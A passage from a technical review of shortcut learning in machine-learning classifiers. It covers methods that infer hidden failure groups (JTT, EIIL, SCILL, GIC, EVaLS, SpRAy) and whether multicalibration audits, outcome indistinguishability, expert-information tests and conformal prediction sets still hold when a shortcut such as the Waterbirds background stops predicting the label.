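| Only the shortcut | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The environment labels make it easy to tell the causal part from the shortcut. The causal part agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut agrees 90% of the time in the first and 70% in the second. In the mixture, each part agrees 80% of the time, so the flip rates are (0.2, 0.2). If the two parts swapped roles, the mixed data would be exactly the same, so any method that identifies the cause correctly from the mixed data alone in one case would get it wrong in the other.

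Outcomes do not help here, because the table already includes them. *ZIN* (2022) gave an earlier impossibility example of this kind for ordinary data, and in its experiments IRM recovered the invariant feature when given the environment labels. Chen, Bian and colleagues tested two methods that infer environments for graphs, and both did worse than ordinary training.

Chen, Bian and colleagues propose two conditions for learning to be feasible. The shortcut's relation to the label must differ between at least two environments, and either the causal part or the shortcut must be consistently more closely related to the label than the other. The second condition rules out the tie at (0.2, 0.2) but doesn't determine which part is causal. For example, a mixture with flip rates of 0.25 and 0.15 could come from a causal part at 0.25 and a shortcut at 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in the other, or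 from a causal part at 0.15 and a shortcut at 0.2 and 0.3, and both possibilities satisfy the two conditions. Their method distinguishes the two parts using an assistant model, which it assumes has learned the shortcut.

### Inferring groups from a model's errors

Most methods that infer groups assume that an ordinarily trained model relies on the shortcut, so its errors show where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the cases the first misclassified. In the toy example, the errors of a shortcut-only model are exactly the failure group. MC-Pseudolabel used a softer version of this assumption on VesselPower, treating the chance of belonging to a hidden minority as proportional to an earlier model's squared error.

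The assumption fails if the first model relies on the causal feature. In the (0.2, 0.2) mixture, a model that relied on that feature would also be wrong on 20% of cases, and upweighting those errors would train the second model to rely on the shortcut.

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) introduced a related method, EIIL. It searches for a way to split the training data into two environments so that the relation between a reference model's predictions and the labels differs as much as possible between them. If the reference model uses only the shortcut, one environment gets the examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and the other gets the rest. EIIL then looks for a predictor that works in both. The proof that this split exposes the shortcut as strongly as possible requires a reference model that ignores the causal feature entirely. The guarantee doesn't cover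 models that use both features, as a Waterbirds network does, although EIIL still helped on that dataset.

In *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) derive two conditions that inferred groups must meet, assuming that the causal feature and the shortcut are independent given the label.

The "falsity exposure" condition requires any part of the shortcut that predicts the label to do so differently in different groups. If a part predicts the label equally well in every group, it looks like a cause and the final model may use it. This can happen when there are two shortcuts, because EIIL divides the cases by the stronger one, and the weaker one keeps the same relation to the label in both groups.

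Their second condition, "label balance", requires the same proportion of each label in every group. Otherwise even a predictor based only on the causal feature will seem to vary between groups. When EIIL divided MultiNLI, the ratio of the first label to the second was 2.87 to 1 in one group and about 1 to 6 in the other. If a readout of the causal feature were 90% reliable, a reading that indicated the second label would be correct 76% of the time in the first group and 98% of the time in the other. A method that requires invariance would penalise the readout for this difference.

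Their own method, SCILL, divides the cases by the reference model's output until that output no longer predicts the label within any group. These groups resemble level sets of the shortcut predictor. SCILL then reweights the cases to balance the labels. They tested it on handwritten digits with two shortcuts, a colour and a patch, where label noise limits a predictor that uses only the digit to 75% accuracy. With settings chosen on source data, ordinary training and EIIL both scored 50.6% on test images, no better than guessing, and SCILL scored 62.5%. On a test of sentence pairs designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts, ordinary training scored 64.9%, EIIL 65.4% and SCILL 69.1%. Like EIIL, SCILL still needs a reference model that follows only the shortcuts.

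### Comparing two datasets

Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, use a second dataset in place of environment labels. Their method, GIC, assumes that the groups occur there in different proportions, for example with more waterbirds on land. It trains a classifier on the representation to output a guess at the shortcut's value, ŝ, by minimising

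$$H(y,\hat s)-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y\mid\hat s)\,\|\,P_{\text{comparison}}(y\mid\hat s)\big).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy between the guess ŝ and the label y, which is small when ŝ predicts y well in the training data. The second term rewards a guess whose relation to the label changes between the two datasets, and γ now sets its weight. A causal feature would do well only on the first term. A version for unlabelled comparison data replaces y in the second term with the representation.

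If the two datasets have the same mix of groups, the second term has no difference to detect and GIC reduces to ordinary training, as expected from the impossibility argument. Han and Zou suggest that analysts without a second dataset can resample the training data according to a model's errors, but this again assumes that errors identify the failure group.

GIC found more than 60% of the minority-group cases on every dataset, and more than 80% on CelebA, CivilComments and a set of coloured digits. The next table compares worst-group accuracies. GIC's figures come from combining its inferred groups with Mixup, which trains on blends of cases with the same label but different shortcut values. The last row uses the same kind of training with recorded groups.

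| Method | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.4% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 67.3% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| EIIL | 65.5% | 77.2% | 81.7% | 67.0% |
| GIC | 72.2% | 86.3% | 89.4% | 72.5% |
| True groups | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

GIC's results come within three percentage points of those obtained with true groups on Waterbirds, and within about one point elsewhere. These figures overstate what an analyst could achieve without any group labels, because Han and Zou decided when to stop training by checking worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. The JTT and EIIL results also depend on such data.

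An auditor also could not identify the failure group at prediction time from GIC's output alone. The guess ŝ is a function of the input, so it is available for a new photograph, but the failure group consists of cases where ŝ disagrees with y, which is unknown for a new photograph. A user would learn that the background is water but not whether the bird is a landbird.

### Doing without group labels altogether

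*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for group labels in validation as well. Its method, EVaLS, retrains the last layer on equal numbers of the highest-loss and lowest-loss cases in each class of a held-out set. EVaLS chooses its settings by the worst accuracy over environments that EIIL infers. It assumes that minority cases have clearly different losses from the rest, and the paper's analysis shows that this can fail if the two groups' scores overlap too much.

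EVaLS reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds and 85.3% on CelebA, which is 4.5 and 3 percentage points below last-layer retraining with true groups. On UrbanCars, an image dataset with two shortcuts, the recorded groups covered only one of them. EVaLS scored 82.1% there, compared with 79.6% for last-layer retraining and 18.7% for ordinary training. Using a partial list of groups can be worse than using none, because the correction then targets the known shortcut and leaves the other in place.

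EIIL's two inferred environments differ only moderately in their share of a minority group. Ghaznavi and colleagues found that the difference averaged 28.7 percentage points on the datasets with spurious correlations, but only 0.8 points in the class with a minority group on CivilComments, where the division was almost random with respect to the group. They say that EVaLS is consistent with *ZIN*'s impossibility result because it only makes a model rely less on whatever that model has already learned to use, and doesn't try to identify shortcuts in general.

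*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) shows that a rough inferred group can still be useful. Its method flagged 462 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, including 169 from the failure group. Those 169 images make up 70.4% of the failure group and 36.6% of the flagged set. As a proxy for the failure group, the flagged set is wrong about 7.6% of the images, while flagging nothing would be wrong about only 5%, so the proxy bounds from earlier would assign it no value. Yet rebalancing the training data with the inferred groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true groups and 57.3% for the baseline. Rebalancing only requires the flagged set to have a much higher proportion of failures than the rest of the data.

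### When the failure group has ten members

The benchmarks in these tests have at least dozens of examples in each minority group. Delzer and Bender (2026) examined a harder and perhaps more realistic setting in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images for training and validation, including ten from each minority group, eight of which were for training.

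Seven of the nine trained networks reached 100% accuracy on every training group, although their worst-group accuracy on test images ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. JTT could not have collected any errors from these finished networks, because they had memorised the training images on which the shortcut fails.

Delzer and Bender inferred the groups with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). For each image, SpRAy computes a map of what contributed to the network's answer. It then clusters similar maps, and a person decides which clusters reflect a shortcut. The assumption is that the network's reliance on the shortcut leaves a distinct and consistent pattern. The table shows what fraction of the images SpRAy assigned to each minority group really belonged there.

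| Task | Shortcut | Correct in the minority groups |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 82% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |
| Blond hair or not | Sex | No usable labels |

The 20% means that six of the 30 images in that inferred group were classified correctly. Delzer and Bender made two versions of every dataset except the follicles, and the table shows the more successful version for smiling and for cancer. In the other smiling version, they could not obtain any usable labels, and in the other cancer version, they could not obtain usable labels for one of the two classes.

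Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers inspected many plots by hand, already knowing which shortcut to look for. They doubt that someone without that knowledge could have reproduced the results. SpRAy sometimes found a different pattern, grouping some tissue images by a black bar across the picture and the blond-hair images by background colour. These may be real, unintended shortcuts, which would be useful to know about, but they were not the ones being tested.

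Poor labels can make a correction harmful. On the cancer images in the table, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% with true groups, but lowered it to 38.6% with inferred ones. The comparison is noisy because the validation sets used to choose the final models had only two images per minority group. On the smiling images, group DRO did much better with inferred groups (40.8%) than with true ones (4.8%).

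The most consistent method in their study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, used no group labels. It alters each image just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher then checks whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its original label. This method had the highest average accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, and raised it from 51.3% to 79.6% on the smiling images in the table. The teacher in these experiments was a second network trained on balanced data, but Delzer and Bender expect a human expert to take that role in practice. The method would then need someone who can already recognise the causal feature, instead of group labels.

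## What does the guarantee say about confident predictions once the shortcut breaks?

A predictor that has passed a multicalibration audit can still be wrong in half of its 95%-confident predictions once the shortcut breaks. The audit compares predictions with outcomes on source data. Its result carries over to a target distribution only if the auditors can represent how that distribution differs from the source. Auditors whose only input is the shortcut cannot represent a change in how often the shortcut fails.

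### Changes that auditors can express

Let w(x) be the density ratio, which is how much more likely a case x is under the target distribution than under the source. If outcomes depend on x in the same way in both, an average over the target equals an average over the source in which each case has weight w:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y-f]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(Y-f)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the violation that an auditor equal to w would find. If w belongs to the auditor class, the source audit also tests the predictor on the target, without any target data. Auditors usually take values between 0 and 1, but w can be larger. If its largest value is M, the auditor is w/M and the average error on the target is at most αM. If the class contains only an approximation h, the bound is the violation for h plus the average of |w − h| over the source, because each prediction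 is off by at most 1.

In *Universal adaptability*, Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) used this argument to estimate averages in new populations. For each target, the usual method estimates how likely a person with given features is to come from the source or the target, then uses that estimate to reweight the source data. They proved a bound for a single predictor audited on the source over a class of such weights. On any target, its error in estimating the average outcome exceeds that of the usual method by at most α plus a term for how badly the class fits the true weights. They call the condition multicalibration but note that it is the weaker variant often called multiaccuracy.

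They tested it on 15-year death rates in two American health surveys. The rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target survey, largely because the surveys sampled different mixes of people. A random forest trained on the source overestimated the target's rate by 1.1 percentage points, and auditing with ridge regression reduced this to 0.5 points. Auditing also reduced the error in 11 of the 12 demographic groups they report, but for people aged 75 and over the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points.

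The surveys recorded age, ethnicity, smoking and other relevant features, so the auditors could express much of the difference. In a second experiment, Kim, Kern and colleagues estimated voting rates from online interviews and created artificial targets with increasingly severe shifts. Auditing with decision trees worked well when a decision tree had generated the shift, but left considerable error when a logistic model had, because trees were then the wrong class.

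Ye and Li extend the result from the average error to multicalibration itself. If the class contains the product of each group with a candidate density ratio, the predictor stays multicalibrated on those groups in the target. The tolerance grows by a constant times the root mean square distance between w and the nearest candidate. They also point out that every non-negative auditor h defines a shift that the audit covers, the one that reweights cases in proportion to h. The average error after that shift is at most α/E[h]. If h picks out a group with share γ, this bound is the familiar α/γ, so moving to a population made up entirely of one audited group is an extreme case of a covered shift.

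### A shortcut that fails more often

In the two-feature example, the predictor gives 0.95 or 0.05 according to the shortcut S. Suppose the rate at which S disagrees with the causal feature C changes from 5% to q in the target. The density ratio is then q/0.05 on the failure group and (1 − q)/0.95 elsewhere, or 10 and 0.53 at q = 0.5. Cases with S = 1 occur both inside and outside the failure group, so no function of S can equal the ratio.

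The table compares this with two milder changes.

| Change in the target | Density ratio | Function of S? | Correct when f = 0.95 | Correct when f = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S = 1 in 80% of cases instead of 50% | 1.6 if S = 1, 0.4 if S = 0 | Yes | 95% | 95% |
| C = 1 in 20% of cases, S still agrees 95% of the time | 0.4 if C = 1, 1.6 if C = 0 | No | 83% | 99% |
| S fails in 50% of cases | 10 if C and S differ, 0.53 if they agree | No | 50% | 50% |

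In the first row, more photographs have water backgrounds, but each background is as reliable as before, so calibration transfers. In the second, waterbirds become rarer, which makes predictions of "waterbird" overconfident even though the shortcut has not weakened and overall accuracy is still 95%. In the third, the predictor's mean squared error is 0.45, worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 0.5 for every photograph.

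The transfer theorem assumes that outcomes depend on the input in the same way in both distributions. This assumption holds in the third row if the input contains both C and S, because C always determines the label. It fails if the input is S alone, because the share of S = 1 cases that are positive falls from 95% to 50%. Wu and colleagues trace such changes to missing variables, so they use auditors with access to outcomes.

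The best approximation to the ratio by a function of S is 1 in every case, the value it would have if the distribution had not changed. At q = 0.5, its root mean square distance from the true ratio is 2.06. Adding a term of that size to the tolerance leaves no guarantee, because an average error in a probability cannot exceed 1. For the same reason that the best approximation is 1, monitoring the deployed system without labels would not reveal the change. S is still 1 in half the cases, and the predictor still outputs 0.95 and 0.05 equally often, so neither the representation nor the predictions drift.

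The average outcome would not reveal the problem either. Half of the target cases are positive and the average prediction is 0.5, so the estimate of the average outcome, which is what universal adaptability concerns, is still exactly right. Detecting the errors requires obtaining target outcomes and comparing them with the predictions at each level.

Waterbirds comes close to this example. Landbirds on water are 10.1 times as common in its test set as in its training set, and waterbirds on land are 9.5 times as common, while the two groups whose backgrounds match the bird are about half as common. The background-only predictor gives every image with a water background an 85% chance of showing a waterbird, but only 22% of those in the test set do. It gives images with land backgrounds a 98% chance of showing a landbird, and 78% of those in the test set do.

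Auditors with access to both features can express the ratio. If their checks at each level allow no error, a predictor that passes must output C, so it is correct at every failure rate. If the checks instead allow an error of α on the source, the violation at q = 0.5 could still reach 10α, because the shift makes the failure group ten times as common.

### Failure groups missing from the source data

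If the source contains no failures, no finite density ratio exists, and an estimate based on reweighting would have to give infinite weight to cases that nobody has collected. The skin-lesion photographs that Le and colleagues studied are an example, because none of the malignant lesions had a coloured patch beside it.

Better auditors don't solve this problem. Suppose S always equals C in the source. The predictors f = S and f = C then give identical, perfect predictions on every source case. Both pass any audit with zero violation, even if the auditors see C, S and the outcome. In a target where S fails half the time, f = S makes wrong predictions with complete confidence in half of the cases, while f = C is never wrong.

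The protection weakens gradually as the failure group gets rarer in the source. If failures make up 0.1% of the source and 50% of the target, the ratio on the failure group is 500. An auditor that matched the ratio exactly would need a tolerance of 0.0001 on the source to keep the target's average error below 0.05. If a share δ of the target has no counterpart in the source, those cases alone can add as much as δ to the average error, whatever the tolerance.

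Removing a group from the population sets its ratio to zero, which an auditor for the remaining cases can express, but adding a group that the source lacked requires new data. Pooling several hospitals' records may supply that data if at least one hospital has such patients.

### Asking for help when unsure

A common safeguard is to have a model refer uncertain cases to a person, such as those in which its confidence is below 90%. The shortcut-only predictor is 95% confident about everything, so under this rule it never refers a case and its error rate is q. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the predictor would refer every case if the threshold were above 95% and none otherwise.

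The earlier predictor that also used D, a 90% reliable readout of the causal feature, does better. It gives probabilities of 0.994 or 0.006 when S and D agree, and 0.68 or 0.32 when they disagree. The rule refers the cases where they disagree.

| Shortcut failure rate q | Shortcut only: referred | Shortcut only: errors among the rest | With readout: referred | With readout: errors among the rest |
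|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 5% | 14% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% | 26% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

The readout cuts the number of wrong answers that escape referral to a tenth, even though the predictor sides with the shortcut whenever the readout and the shortcut disagree. A rise in referrals is also a warning that the shortcut has weakened. But the model is still far too confident in the answers it keeps. At q = 0.5, its confidence in them is 99.4%, but 10% are wrong. This table also assumes that the readout's mistakes are unrelated to the shortcut, and the mixed neurons in the skin-lesion network give some reason to doubt that.

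### What a certificate can claim about confident errors

A certificate can limit confident errors under a specified set of changes. Suppose a predictor has passed its audit at tolerance α, and the target differs from the source by a density ratio w that never exceeds M. Suppose also that the class contains the auditor that equals w/M where the prediction is at least 0.95 and zero elsewhere. If such predictions make up a share r of the target, then

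$$\text{fraction of them that are wrong}\;\le\;0.05+\frac{\alpha M}{r}.$$

The total error of the confident predictions in the target equals the auditor's violation multiplied by M. In the first row of the table of changes, M = 1.6 and r = 0.8, so with α = 0.01 at most 7% of the predictions at 0.95 are wrong.

Without the condition on the auditor class, a much weaker bound still holds. If no kind of case becomes more than M times as common, confident errors can't become more than M times as common either. With M = 10, a source error rate of 5% can rise to at most 50%, which the two-feature example reaches exactly at q = 0.5. The bound is useful only to someone who can justify a small M, and they can't do that from a record of past inputs to φ when φ omits the feature that changes.

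Neither bound determines where the errors fall. On the source population, a 5% error rate at 95% confidence is what calibration requires, and in the example all of those errors are in the failure group. A certificate containing only "multicalibrated at α = 0.01" therefore leaves out most of what a user needs. It should also include the inputs the auditors received, the functions they searched, the source population, and the changes in that population under which the result still holds.

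### Access to the predictor and its code

An outside inspector might get more than a list of predictions. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, use the comparison of real and simulated outcomes described earlier, but vary what the inspector can see. If ỹ is an outcome simulated from the predictor's probability, the requirement for every inspection program A in a chosen class is

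$$\big|\Pr[A(x,y;f)=1]-\Pr[A(x,\tilde y;f)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon .$$

They distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival.

1. With no access, the board sees patients' files and outcomes but no predictions. Passing is essentially equivalent to multiaccuracy.
2. With sample access, it also sees the prediction for each patient in the sample. Passing is essentially equivalent to multicalibration.
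3. With oracle access, it can run the predictor on any patient it likes, including invented ones.
4. With code access, it can read the full program.

The upper levels allow much stronger tests. With sample access, a predictor only about 1/ε² times as large as the inspection programs can pass. With oracle access, no predictor of comparable efficiency can pass in some cases, under a standard assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks. Dwork, Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors of high-stakes algorithms should at least be able to query them.

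Oracle access would be valuable for finding a shortcut if the inspector can submit photographs. Pasting the same gull onto a forest and then onto a lake would show that the background changes the prediction. The inspector only needs to know that moving a bird doesn't change its species, so the test doesn't require outcomes for the new images.

But an inspector who receives only φ(x) cannot use the code to recover what φ discarded. In the two-feature example, f is the true average of Y given S, so (S, Y) has the same distribution as (S, Ỹ). The code is also the same in both cases. Any inspection program that takes S, an outcome and the code therefore gives each answer equally often for real and simulated outcomes, so its advantage is exactly zero.

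Reading the code would show that the predictor uses only S, which is a good reason for suspicion if S is the background of a photograph. But the same predictor would be the best possible one if S really carried all the available information about the label, so the suspicion has to come from knowledge about birds. An inspector who also has the original photographs is in a much better position, because the code gives access to every inner layer, and an earlier layer may still contain information about the bird in a form that a simple auditor can use.

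Dwork, Kim and colleagues also warn that a detailed representation isn't necessarily sufficient to determine the outcome. Almost everyone's genome is unique, but it doesn't determine whether they will repay a loan. Similarly, every photograph of empty scenery could be unique without showing which bird had just left the frame.

The proposed remedy is to add information to the representation, collect new labelled data and resume the correction loop from the existing predictor. Only a limited number of additions can expose a substantial violation, because correcting each violation brings the predictions substantially closer to the true probabilities. The same argument shows that the ordinary loop stops. The theory doesn't identify which feature to add.

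### What a human expert could add

A person who looks at the bird may supply that feature. Alur and colleagues give a test for whether an expert's judgments contain information that a class of models lacks. They divide the cases into subsets in which no model's covariance with the outcome exceeds α, such as the level sets of a multicalibrated predictor. They then measure the covariance between the expert's prediction Ŷ and the outcome within each subset.

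For models that give yes-or-no answers, they prove the following. If in each subset some model in the class accounts for everything the expert's prediction reveals about the outcome, then

$$\big|\mathrm{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)\big|\le\sqrt{\alpha/2}$$

within every subset. A larger covariance proves that no model in the class can fully explain the expert's contribution.

The test is hard to pass when the failure group is rare. In the two-feature example, a person who always identifies the bird correctly has a covariance with the outcome of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 among cases with S = 1, which exceeds the threshold only if α is below 0.0045. For a person who is right 60% of the time, the covariance is 0.0095 and α must be below 0.0002. Functions of S are constant in this subset, so α is zero and either person would pass with enough data. With a richer class and an ordinary tolerance such as α = 0.01,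 even the person who is always right would fail.

The chest X-ray experiment is a real example of α = 0, because all eight models gave the same answer for 148 patients. The published percentages are consistent with 106 patients with a collapsed lung and 42 without. These figures give covariances of about 0.055, 0.041 and 0.025 for the three radiologists, each more than two standard errors from zero. Alur and colleagues also prove that using an expert's prediction within a subset lowers the mean squared error by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a term for the tolerance. For the first radiologist this is about 0.012, a modest improvement on the error of 0.203 from giving all 148 patients the same calibrated probability.

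The radiologists did not beat the models on average. For two other conditions, fluid around the lungs and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), at least two of the three radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. Results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs looked similar but were too uncertain to support a conclusion.

An expert may pass the test without extra information by using a rule outside the model class. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) notes that this cannot happen if the class contains every function the expert could feasibly compute. An expert who passes must then have information missing from the data. The eight X-ray models fall far short of such a class.

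It is harder to use the expert's judgments well once the shortcut breaks. Alur and colleagues assume that the distribution stays the same, and their method learns from source data how much weight to give the expert in each subset. Suppose the expert identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time. The learned combination is then identical to the predictor with the readout D. When the expert reports a landbird on water, the combination still gives a 68% probability of a waterbird, because the background was more reliable than the expert on the source. In a target where the shortcut is useless, the expert would be right in 90% of such disagreements, but the combination would still favor the class that matches the background.

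A system that refers only uncertain cases may also never consult the expert. Sending a random sample of confident cases for review avoids this. In 100 confident predictions from the shortcut-only model, a reviewer who is always right should find about 5 errors on the source, about 50 at q = 0.5, and about 20 even at q = 0.2. A fairly small sample could therefore show that the stated confidence no longer holds.

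### Prediction sets have the same limit

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty by returning a set of possible labels. It uses labelled data to make the sets large enough to contain the true label at a given rate, such as 90%. The basic method guarantees this rate only on average over the population, so the sets can miss the true label much more often in some groups.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from the fact that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every input from a finite sample without further assumptions, unless its sets are uninformative. They instead require that

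$$\mathbb{E}\big[h(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y\in \hat C(X)\}-0.9\big)\big]=0\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in a chosen class,}$$

where the indicator is 1 if the set contains the true label. This is multiaccuracy with coverage in place of the prediction error, as they point out. For a finite-dimensional linear class, they guarantee at least 90% coverage under every reweighting of the inputs by a non-negative member. The guarantee holds for any sample size and needs no assumptions about the data distribution beyond independent sampling.

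One experiment applied the method to American communities, predicting violent crime rates from demographic data. The class contained reweightings by the percentage of residents in each of four racial groups. The method's prediction sets reached the 90% coverage target under every reweighting, whereas the basic method's sets reached it only on average. Coverage also improved in communities where a group's percentage was especially high, although the class contained no separate auditor for those communities.

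In the two-feature example, with only S available and a 90% target, the prediction set contains the single label that S suggests. This set contains the true label in 95% of source cases, however they are reweighted by S, but in only 50% of target cases at q = 0.5 and in none of the failure group. With a 99% target, a non-randomised method would have to return both labels for every case. Those sets would always contain the true label, whatever the failure rate, but they would not distinguish between cases.

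For very flexible classes, Gibbs and colleagues give up exact coverage and estimate the coverage their sets achieve under each reweighting. In the crime data, these estimates showed that coverage was too low in communities with older residents. This warning is useful, but it again applies only to reweightings that are functions of the available features. *HappyMap* (2023) extends universal adaptability to prediction sets but still assumes that outcomes depend on the input in the same way in both distributions.

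Choosing the class is also difficult in practice. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) compared several methods on corrupted photographs and on wildlife images from different cameras. The appropriate class was hard to define for either kind of shift, so the paper used a generic one based on similarity between inputs.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows the reweighting to depend on the label as well as the input. In the two-feature example, the groups defined this way can include the failure group, which is the cases where S and Y differ. No predictor that uses only S can satisfy auditors that check such groups, but a prediction set can, by containing both labels. To reach 90% coverage both inside and outside the failure group, at least 80% of the sets must contain both labels. This removes most of the confident errors by leaving the label undecided.
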